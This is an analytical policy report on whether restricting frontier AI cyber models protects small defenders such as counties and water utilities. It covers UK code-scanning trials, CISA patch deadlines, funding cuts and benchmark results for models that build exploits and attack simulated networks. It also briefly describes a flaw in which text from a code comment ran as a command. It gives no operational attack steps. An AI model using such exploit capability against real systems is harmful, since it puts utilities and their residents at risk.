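The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* gives a fuller account of the British government's own tests. Nine government organizations spent a month looking for flaws in their public code. They met weekly, with help from specialists at the UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

They identified 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding or £1,400 per organization. The organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some findings were already known and had other protections in place. The Centre did not publish how many were critical or how many of the others had a fix, so the 407 can't be compared directly with the repair rates for open-source software.

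One critical flaw was in the automated system that a government digital service used to process changes to its code. Outsiders can propose changes to public code, and such systems normally limit what unknown contributors can make them do. But a comment on a proposed change could also start this system, which copied text from the comment into a command and ran it. By hiding instructions in a comment, an attacker could have run them on the machine that processed the code and possibly stolen the passwords and keys stored there.

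The teams tried different ways to keep false alarms under control:

- One team passed each project through six AI stages that checked one another's work. In one case the AI lowered a finding's severity after it discovered a backup mechanism. A person then checked every line of the results.
- Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first and had a model investigate the results. The model looked for ways to combine several small weaknesses into one attack.
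- A third team turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions, so that other staff could repeat the same checks.

The third approach could help small governments most. A state could pay experts to write instructions for checking common municipal software and settings, and each county could run them with its own model. A county employee would still have to judge the answers and make the repairs, but wouldn't have to work out what to ask the model.

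The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it. With a well-designed process, many models at or near the frontier performed about equally well at scanning code. If the same is true for the county's code, a restricted model may add little to what the county could already do with a public one. That conclusion covers scanning and may not extend to harder work, such as building an exploit.

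These organizations owned the code, had people who could change it and could ask national specialists for help, so they were not short of expertise. The £13,000 also excludes staff time, which made up nearly all of the county's estimated cost. The exercise shows how cheaply a capable team can find flaws, but the Centre warned that findings can overload the people who have to fix them.

A second British exercise was closer to the county's needs because its aim was to find bad settings. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how UK AI Security Institute staff spent two weeks using models to check their own cloud platform. But these staff, too, were engineers and security specialists who knew the system well. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans to extend its own tests to more departments and to code that isn't public.

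### How many water systems have free help reached?

Two American programs work directly with water utilities. One of them, Project Watershed 250, began in Texas on August 31 and will run for six months. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and Fortinet, are providing services (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, runs the pilot, with CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency as federal partners. The White House had been planning it for months before the summer's attacks.

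Utilities that take part get security assessments, hands-on help with repairs and some newer defensive tools. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* (2026), but there seems to be no public count of how many have enrolled. If each of the 13 companies helped 20 different utilities, the pilot would reach 260, or about 2.5% of the total. That could be enough to learn from before the program expands to other states, as the White House intends.

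The National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers linked to the University of Chicago, launched the Water Watch Center in August to serve utilities with fewer than 10,000 customers. The center pays security companies, initially five, to advise these utilities on defense and watch their systems for intruders, as Geller (2026) explains in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*.

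The center monitors utilities for intruders rather than searching for flaws. If an intruder logs in to the town's tank controller, an analyst may notice and call the operator, even though nobody has found or fixed the weakness that let the intruder in. There is no sign that the service depends on a restricted AI model, but it shows how many small utilities a free program can reach.

By late November the center had helped utilities in 26 states. More than 100 systems had contacted it, according to Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*. MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026) describes them as utilities that had either expressed interest or were already getting help, so the number with working monitoring could be much lower.

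About 50,000 community water systems supply American homes year-round, and 91% of them are small enough to be eligible for the center's help, according to Food Manufacturing's *Partnership Aids Rural Water Security*. The center has heard from roughly 0.2% of these 45,500 or so systems. It averaged about 30 new contacts a month in its first three and a half months, and at that pace it would take about 125 years to hear from the rest.

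Larger national totals make the share even smaller. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* counts 156,000 public water systems, more than 97% of which serve fewer than 10,000 customers. That total includes places with their own wells, such as schools and campgrounds. Many of these have little equipment that an attacker could reach over the internet, so the community systems are a fairer comparison.

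Even 45,500 may be too many to compare against, because a village whose operator turns the pump on by hand has little need for intrusion monitoring. The best comparison would be with the number of small utilities whose controllers are reachable from the internet, but there seems to be no good national figure. Attackers targeted more than 100 systems in July, about as many as have contacted the center. If the two groups are mostly the same utilities, the center is reaching many of the places in greatest danger, but nobody has published how much they overlap.

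The people behind the center had earlier improved security at individual utilities in seven states, but that work also showed how hard it would be to help the whole sector, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Water Watch Center Launches to Defend Rural Utilities From Cyberattacks* (2026). They are now working with a state group in Maryland to find more rural utilities, especially those that supply military sites.

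Ordinary grants may reach utilities faster. Water Online (2026) reported that New York announced awards of $50,000 for assessments and $100,000 for improvements at more than 150 water systems, and raised the fund from $2.5 million to $9 million. This one state program was aimed at more systems than have contacted the national center. But grants are expensive: $9 million shared among 150 systems is $60,000 each, and giving that amount to all 45,500 small community systems would cost about $2.7 billion.

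### Who can repair a pump controller?

Besides money and models, many utilities need workers who understand how to protect physical equipment, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* pointed out when OpenAI announced its $1 billion.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in the town's tank controller, and the manufacturer has an update. Installing the update restarts the controller, which stops the pump. If the tank is nearly empty, water pressure could fall across the town. Somebody has to know how long the tank will last, run the pump by hand if the restart fails, and restore the old program if the update doesn't work.

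The AI companies reply that they now send people as well as software. Anthropic's program includes on-site engineers, and OpenAI's includes training and technical help. This is an improvement on giving a utility only a login and some credits. The town's operator already understands the pump, so an engineer who understands the security problem could plan the update with him in an afternoon.

But Anthropic's engineers work with the program's partner companies, so the town gets a visit only if one of those companies serves it. Sabin also found it unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. Johnson quotes Anthropic as writing that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix."

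By a rough estimate, sending enough engineers would be affordable. If each of the 45,500 small community systems needed one engineer for one week a year, and each engineer could make 40 visits a year, the country would need about 1,140 engineers. At $250,000 each, they would cost around $285 million a year, less than a third of OpenAI's commitment. Hiring them would be the harder part, because few people understand both security and water equipment. Training existing operators could reduce the number needed, but a small utility loses that investment when its only trained operator leaves.

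### Could a pilot show that it prevented attacks?

Counting prevented attacks is hard even for a well-run program. Suppose Watershed 250 helps 260 utilities for six months. If attackers kept targeting systems at July's rate, about 100 a month out of 50,000, they would reach about three of the 260 without the program. If the program stopped half of those attacks, the total would fall by one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

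Texas could measure something more common, the number of utilities with a controller that anyone on the internet can reach, and measure it again six months later. If more utilities apply than the pilot can serve, the state could choose among them by lottery and compare those that got help with those still waiting. If exposed controllers disappear much faster at the utilities that got help, the program probably made those utilities safer, even if nobody can name an attack it stopped.

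## What do CISA's guidance and public support offer small defenders?

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch their systems. It has no such power over a county, a private hospital or a town's water utility, so it offers them advice and free services.

| What CISA provides | Who has to follow it | What the county could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| KEV catalog and patching deadlines | Federal civilian agencies, and contractors if their contracts require it | A list of flaws under attack and a rule for ranking patches |
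| Vulnerability scanning | Federal civilian agencies | Free scans of its internet-facing systems |
| Cybersecurity Performance Goals | Nobody | A checklist of basic practices |
| Secure-by-design guidance | Nobody | Questions to ask its suppliers |

CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* lists practices such as fixing known vulnerabilities, and says a county can assess itself against them or ask one of CISA's regional advisers for help. CISA's secure-by-design guidance is for software makers and recommends, for example, that they stop shipping products with default passwords. The land-records supplier can ignore this guidance unless enough counties make following it a condition of buying.

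### Three days, 14 days or the next upgrade

CISA started the KEV catalog in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. Agencies that missed a date faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued new deadlines in Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) said one reason was that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The directive seems to be the agency's main guidance so far on the rise in AI-found vulnerabilities. The deadlines are the same whether a person or a model found the flaw.

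An agency has to answer four questions about each flaw. Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network? Is the flaw in the KEV catalog? Can an attacker automate the attack? Does the attack give total or only partial control of the software? The answers determine the deadlines below, which come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Exposed to the public? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
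|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total or partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

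CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local bodies to follow the same rules, AFCEA reports. Following them would have made a big difference in the land-records example. Anyone can reach the county's upload page, an attacker could probably automate the attack, and it would give him control of the server. A federal agency would therefore have three days to install the update. The county took 45 days, and criminals started using the flaw on day 10.

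The county could also extend the deadline to 60 days by taking the upload page off the public internet. But if CISA then added the flaw to the KEV catalog, the deadline would drop back to three days, and the county would have to check whether someone had already broken in.

Three of the four questions have the same answer for everyone who runs the software, so a state agency could answer them once for all its counties. Answering the fourth, about exposure, requires someone who knows the individual county's network.

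The rules also let an agency postpone some patches. At one large federal agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. In the earlier estimate, 341 patches reached the county in October 2026 and its employee could install 100. If the county had the same mix as the federal agency, about 205 of the 341 could wait. The backlog of patches with a deadline would then grow by 36 a month, while the full backlog was growing by 241. The county's mix may differ, since a small office could have a larger share of its systems facing the internet.

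The county probably can't do the check for intruders. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarizes CISA's recommended schedule, under which an agency should work out the scope of the problem within two hours of the KEV listing, collect evidence and patch within a day, and finish a written report within three days. An employee with four hours a week for security averages less than two hours of that work every three days.

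Some federal rules may help the county indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires those services to follow matching patching rules by December 7, 2026. If the county uses one of them, the supplier may fix flaws faster for the county too. But some suppliers run a separate version for government customers, and the county may be on the ordinary one.

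### Do the catalog and the free scans speed up patching?

Bitsight conducted the largest study of the catalog's effect outside the federal government, scanning more than a million organizations, including schools and local governments. The Record's *KEV list vulnerabilities patched significantly faster* reports a median repair time of 174 days for flaws in the catalog and 621 days for other flaws. Organizations fixed listed flaws used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws, according to Proteus Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*.

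Bitsight concluded that the catalog was helping, although 174 days to fix a listed flaw is still almost six months. The catalog probably does help somewhat, but CISA lists flaws that criminals are already using, and those flaws also get news coverage and urgent warnings from suppliers, so organizations might have fixed them sooner even without the catalog. A better test would take flaws that criminals began using at about the same time but that CISA listed months apart, and check whether repairs sped up after each listing.

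CISA evaluated its own free scanning, using data on close to 7,800 critical infrastructure organizations from August 2022 to August 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reports that their average repair time fell from 60 days to 30. Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges* adds that repair times fell by 50% for critical KEV flaws and by 25% for high-severity ones. The number of exploitable services found per organization fell from 12 to about eight.

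These are before-and-after figures for organizations that chose to sign up, so they don't show what would have happened without the scans. Enrollment also rose by 201%, which means about two-thirds of the organizations at the end were new. If the original members still had 12 exploitable services each and the newcomers had six, the average would fall to eight even if nobody had fixed anything. Newcomers who patched quickly could have shortened the average repair time in the same way.

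It is also unclear how many of the organizations were small. Healthcare made up 5% of the program, according to Security Boulevard's *Critical Infrastructure Seeing Benefits of Government Program, CISA Says* (2025). That would be about 390 of the 7,800, and some of those were surely large hospitals.

Scanning has a longer record inside the federal government. CISA's *BOD 19-02* describes a substantial decrease in critical flaws more than 30 days old after a 2015 order combined scans with required repairs. Because federal agencies got both, their record is weak evidence of what scans alone would do for a county. The single emailed reports in the French maritime study made no visible difference, but CISA keeps scanning after the first report, and an employee may find it harder to ignore a problem that is reported repeatedly.

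### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, was the first to mention small operators and restricted models together. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance for three purposes:

- Speeding up the defense of civilian federal systems.
- Creating or expanding federal programs and services that improve AI-enabled defensive tools.
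- Making it easier for state and local authorities, and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get security tools. These may include "covered frontier models", where appropriate.

A covered frontier model is one that the National Security Agency has designated, after classified tests, for its advanced cyber capabilities. In principle, CISA could therefore help a rural hospital get access to a model like Mythos.

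However, the order doesn't specify how many small operators should get access or by when. It includes no new money, and implementation depends on funds Congress has already provided. It creates no right that a hospital could enforce in court. Its only passage on grants directs the White House budget office to look for existing funds for applicants *developing* AI vulnerability detection. That description fits a security company better than a hospital that wants to use the company's product.

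The order also invites AI companies to choose their early users together with the government. Officials could use this to include some small utilities, or organizations that serve them, but the order doesn't require it.

CISA issued its patching directive, which covers the first purpose, eight days after the order. There is much less to report on the third purpose, with seemingly no public count of the rural hospitals, community banks or utilities that have received a model with CISA's help.

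The order called for a Treasury clearinghouse on AI vulnerability discovery, with CISA and the National Security Agency as partners. One task of the clearinghouse, which became Gold Eagle, is to coordinate scanning so that several groups don't search the same code. The White House launched it on July 14, according to Mayer Brown (2026), twelve days after the order's deadline.

If Gold Eagle works, it could give the county's IT employee a shorter list of patches that matter. But SecurityWeek reports that the government built it with existing authorities and resources. Part of the work therefore falls to existing staff at CISA, which the administration has been shrinking.

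### From free membership to $1,495 a year

For more than 20 years, federal money let MS-ISAC serve state and local bodies for free. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget. The rest of the federal money ended that September, when CISA's cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security expired, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). MS-ISAC then began to rely on membership fees.

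It had 18,574 members on the day the funding ended. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had 5,618 by June 2026, a loss of about 70%. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their shared view of threats as a result. Kentucky left because it judged that membership wasn't worth the money.

The fall in membership probably overstates the fall in use. Joining had been free, and some members may have done little more than sign up. When the Center for Internet Security began removing organizations that hadn't paid, it started with those that used few of its services. The center concluded in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the cuts' effect on its threat intelligence is "minimal overall", but it now has to sell that intelligence, so it has a reason to be optimistic. Even if its alerts are as good as before, a county that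 has left no longer gets them.

MS-ISAC's lowest fee is $1,495 a year, for members with budgets under $25 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At $50 an hour, that would pay for about 30 hours of the county employee's time, which is more than the county now spends on security in seven weeks. A county with 40,000 residents may have a larger budget and pay a higher fee. In June, MS-ISAC had 1,592 members in the lowest price group, and 254 of them (16%) got a discount or paid nothing.

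A small county does best if its state buys a membership that covers every level of government within the state, as 16 states had done by November.

CISA is replacing the agreement with grants, free tools and expert advice, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments*. Most of these already existed, and a CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive anonymously that the agency would offer "nothing new" in the near future to make up for the lost services.

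Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration has "dramatically downsized" CISA and reorganized its partnership programs, and that many local officials are unsure how much they can rely on the agency. CISA replied that it regularly gives state and local partners threat intelligence, expertise and free tools. A county can still sign up for scans, but it may have to wait longer for a regional adviser if fewer remain.

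A Senate bill would restore MS-ISAC's free services with a $50 million annual grant, according to ITIF's *Congress Can Strengthen State and Local Cybersecurity in One Bill* (2026). OpenAI's $1 billion commitment nominally equals 20 years of that grant, but much of the commitment is access to models, which couldn't pay an analyst's salary.

### Grants that Congress hasn't renewed

A 2021 law created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which provided $1 billion over four years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, the same day as the MS-ISAC agreement. Congress reauthorized the program that November, but only until January 30, 2026, and without money for new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants* (2025).

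The House passed a longer renewal, but the Senate did not. Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026) reported in September that the program had still not been renewed. In June, associations of state and local officials had asked the Senate for $300 million for one year. Technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee have since pressed Congress again, citing faster, AI-powered attacks, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

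States must direct 80% of the grant money toward services for local governments. If Congress approved the $300 million, that share would be $240 million, or about $12,900 for each of MS-ISAC's 18,574 former members. With that amount, the county could buy about five more hours of work a week for a year at $50 an hour, more than doubling the time it has for security. But states often spend the money on shared services, and larger local governments would probably get more than small ones.

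Some funding from earlier grant rounds has yet to arrive. Wisconsin opened applications for its 2024 grants in August 2026 and closed them on October 30. It waived the local contribution for that round, but the 2025 round requires 40%, according to the Wisconsin Division of Enterprise Technology's *Cybersecurity Grants*, so a $10,000 project must first secure $4,000 locally.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps run the program, has also changed what counties can buy with the grants. At first it barred recipients from buying any MS-ISAC services. Last summer it allowed them to buy single services but not a membership that bundles several, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). Grants can now pay for membership too, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC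 Membership and Services*. This helps counties whose states have money left from earlier rounds, but membership is a yearly cost and that money will run out.

FEMA also stopped requiring grant recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, the survey that produced many of the figures on local governments' staffing and maturity. Future surveys may therefore include fewer of the governments that took part only because it was required.

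### Would a few basic controls do more than a model?

Many security practitioners think small organizations should focus less on new AI tools and more on basic protections. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security told Quinlan that a fairly small set of controls can greatly reduce risk, even as the number of known flaws rises. He said most new flaws are in products that governments buy. The county can't repair those products, with or without Mythos, but it can make a break-in harder and less damaging.

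According to Verizon, phishing and stolen or misused passwords together started 22% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses. For a firm with a 10% yearly risk of a breach, requiring MFA everywhere would lower that risk to about 8.9% if it stopped half of those attacks. Stopping half of the attacks that begin with software flaws would lower it to about 8.7%, as estimated earlier.

So the two approaches might prevent a similar number of breaches. The main reason to favor the basics is that the firm can carry them out itself. It can require MFA this month, while halving the attacks through software flaws depends on several suppliers. Some basic measures also work against attacks of every kind. A tested backup limits the damage however the criminal got in, and disconnecting a forgotten server stops attackers from reaching its flaws over the internet, including those nobody has found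 yet.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has built a certificate around this idea. Cyber Essentials covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. To pass, an organization has to install critical updates within 14 days. The scheme is voluntary for most organizations, but some government contracts require the certificate, which gives small firms a commercial reason to make time for it. CISA's Performance Goals include similar controls, but a county that meets them gets no certificate.

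But the basics also take staff time, which a county with one IT employee may not have. Scarlotta told Fox-Sowell that such an employee probably has little time to formalize security practices, and another checklist won't provide more. Suppose the county has 60 office workers. If the employee needs ten hours to set up MFA and half an hour to help each worker, the job takes 40 hours, or ten weeks at four hours a week.

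Model access and basic controls compete for the employee's hours, though not necessarily for money, since AI companies may pay for the model. MFA would take 40 hours, about a third of the 112 that the county would need to get Mythos and use it to check its code, software and settings. A model could shorten the basic work, for instance by writing the instructions for the 60 office workers, but any public model can do that.

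## Does restricting release protect small organizations from attackers?

Delaying attackers would take none of the county employee's time, and part of the benefit is that the added risk starts later. Suppose a firm has a 10% yearly risk of a breach, and criminals with free use of a model like Mythos would raise it to 15%. Keeping the model from them for seven months would give the firm a one-time reduction in risk of about 2.9 percentage points, after which its risk would be 15% a year.

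The head-start argument promises something more lasting. If a supplier repairs a flaw before criminals get the model, they can't use that flaw later. For this to help the county, three conditions have to hold:

- Attackers lack equivalent tools during the delay.
- Suppliers and maintainers release fixes during the delay.
- The county installs those fixes before the delay ends.

### How long attackers had to wait

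Anthropic forecast in June 2026 that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI caught up sooner than expected. Reports in April put it about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. By September 2, OpenAI had announced that its Astra model could find and exploit vulnerabilities independently, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Reach Critical Cybersecurity Capabilities Amid Rising Threats*. But OpenAI also verifies users and blocks misuse, so its progress alone didn't end the delay in criminals getting this capability.

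Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the head-start argument. Anyone can download, run and modify them, including to remove their safeguards, and the developer can't recall them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

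In July, it still looked as if the spring's big jump might take longer to copy. AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in building exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's code. The score for the top US models comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

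| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June) | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July) | 17 | 32% |
| Top US models (closed) | 28.5 | 76% |

Moonshot released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its files in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks.

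In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports that the first test network represented a small company with baseline protections. Starting from inside the network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version that started from outside, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. A successful run cost about $42, and K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

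The test included so few attempts that it could have missed a modest difference between the models. The simulated networks also had nobody watching for intruders, which is often true of small firms, so the result is more relevant to them than to a bank.

Anthropic's forecast therefore came true early for OpenAI and Moonshot. The Chinese company DeepSeek may be a third case. Its open-weight model scored 85.7% on Moonshot's in-house exploit test, compared with 81% for K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

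Two or three companies are fewer than the forecast's "many", but the forecast runs until June. In September, The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reported that Booz Allen had tested 18 models and expected most of them to reach Mythos's level within six months. Booz Allen published its forecast alongside a security product, so it had a reason to make the threat look close.

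Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview on April 7, and Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's files by November 4. That gave those partners about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model, and gave partners that joined in June about five.

### What the restriction kept from criminals

Restricting a model slows criminals down only if they can't get the same abilities elsewhere. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, looked separately at two of those abilities, finding a flaw and building an exploit for it.

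Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to build exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models equal, but they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

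The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits, so searching much more with an older model might have produced much of the same increase.

The data-transfer tool cURL was a harder test because several AI tools had already checked its code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence, because recognizing a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were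 serious.

If Epoch AI is right, the restriction did little to stop criminals from finding flaws but more to stop them from turning flaws into working attacks. The second protection is more useful to the county, since attackers often use flaws that are already on public lists.

Much of that protection may now be gone as well. AISI's December test didn't measure exploit development directly, but K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's in-house test, up from 33.3% for K3. K3 scored almost the same on ExploitBench (32%). That single match is weak evidence that the two tests are about equally hard, but if they are, K3.1 Pro is close to where the best US models were in July.

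### Were the fixes ready in time?

On November 2, two days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the files, only 12% of the open-source flaws reported by Anthropic had a known patch. Even the corrected share was probably below half. The second condition therefore failed for most of these flaws. It held much better for companies such as Mozilla, which repaired their own products within weeks.

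The table tracks three products at the county, with days counted from April 7. The open-weight model arrives on day 211, and all the other dates are invented.

| Product | Flaw found | Update available | County installs it | Result on day 211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Day 30 | Day 50 | Day 52 | Safe for 159 days already |
| Land-records program | Day 60 | Day 200 | Day 245 | Exposed for another 34 days |
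| Door-lock controller, no longer supported | Day 60 | Never | Never | Exposed until the county replaces or disconnects it |

In the second row, the volunteer takes 100 days to write his patch, the supplier takes 40 to ship it, and the county takes its usual 45 to install it. If the county took only 10 days, it would finish on day 210, one day before the model arrived. At its usual speed, it would have needed the update by September 20 to finish before the model arrived.

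Defenders had even less of a head start on flaws found later. Anthropic was still reporting new ones in the autumn, and the head start on a flaw reported in October was a few weeks at most.

Open-weight models are behind again, because the best closed models have kept improving. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 broke into AISI's third simulated network, which had no known weaknesses, in 12 attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke in on every completed run, Faisal reports. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027. Export controls that China proposed in October might delay that, since the draft would restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

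### When a patch gives the flaw away

Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw instead of searching the whole program. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

Better models make it easier to turn a public notice of a flaw into an attack. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write an exploit from a description of a flaw, so a high score suggests that the model could do the same from a public notice. Three security experts quoted by CyberScoop wrote that the time between disclosure and a usable attack is "compressing toward zero".

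Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch is available before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. That would be just long enough for the county in the example. But the patch is public from the first day, and open-source projects also publish the exact change to the code that day.

Finding and fixing more flaws can therefore make a slow installer less safe. The next table compares a flaw that a researcher finds and the supplier patches with the same flaw if no researcher looks for it. It counts the days on which criminals have a working attack and the county has no patch. The assumptions are:

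- After a patch, attacks begin on day 10.
- If no researcher looks, criminals have a 30% chance of finding the flaw themselves. They then use it for 90 days before the supplier releases a patch, and the county takes its usual time to install it.
- The last column raises that chance to 60%, as might happen once criminals have better models.

| County installs patches after | Exposed days if a researcher finds it | Average exposed days if no researcher looks (30%) | Average exposed days if no researcher looks (60%) |
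|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 | 33 | 66 |
| 45 days | 35 | 41 | 81 |
| 90 days | 80 | 54 | 108 |
| 180 days | 170 | 81 | 162 |

If the chance is 30%, the county that patches in 45 days benefits slightly from the researcher's work, but one that takes 90 days would be better off without it. If attacks began one day after the patch instead of ten, the 45-day county would also be slightly worse off, with 44 exposed days compared with 41 without the research.

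With a 60% chance, the researcher's work helps everyone except the very slowest. So the case for finding flaws early gets stronger as criminals get closer to having the same tools. By December they could download such a tool, so it is hard to argue that suppliers should now leave flaws alone.

Anthropic acknowledged this problem in May, describing an interim period of new risks while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. It expects software to become much safer eventually, because developers will catch mistakes before release. That would help the county more with products it buys later than with the land-records server it already has.

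### Have attacks on small organizations increased?

There seem to be no good figures on how AI has changed the number of successful attacks on small organizations. In April, Chmura (2026) forecast in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws. Google's count of newly exploited flaws rose in 2026, but it doesn't measure the number of victims or show whether attackers used AI.

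Anthropic's threat researchers have studied misuse more directly, reporting 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which fit categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. This suggests that AI has mostly helped attackers do familiar things. But the company argues that the catalog does not yet cover what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, such as letting AI direct an attack without human help.

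According to Epoch AI, some skeptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. That is some evidence against a sudden wave of attacks, but GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, and OpenAI could monitor its users. K3.1 Pro's files have been public for about a month, too short a time to judge their effect.

Restricting a model also doesn't stop attackers who don't need one. During July's attacks on water systems, withholding Mythos did nothing to protect a town whose controller anyone could reach over the internet.

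### Restrict first and widen later

Anthropic argued in April for starting with a small group until it had better safeguards, and by October small organizations could apply.

Under this approach, the county got a delay of about seven months and some upstream fixes. But it could not choose which suppliers took part, and the maker of its land-records program was unlikely to be among them. If a supplier did nothing during the delay, its customers were no safer when the delay ended.

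Restricting release also made Anthropic's claims harder to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who found the claims overhyped and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The objection is weaker now, because AISI and other outside groups have tested the model. But in April, a county deciding whether to drop other work and patch faster had to rely largely on Anthropic's description.

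### Verify many defenders early

OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), argues that limiting access to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge". Criminals already benefit from mid-level models, so they won't wait for a few companies to fix their code. OpenAI therefore wanted to equip trusted defenders at every level, with stricter checks for more powerful tools.

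IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025. If criminals can do much of what they want with those models, delaying the release of more capable ones protects small organizations less, and early access for defenders is worth more.

But the plan didn't expect most small defenders to use the models themselves. It acknowledged that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity, and proposed to reach them through security companies, industry organizations and CISA-supported programs. It also gave priority to companies that protect thousands or millions of others, starting with the financial sector. For the county, this is fairly close to Anthropic's approach. The main difference is that a mid-sized supplier or local service provider could get access sooner.

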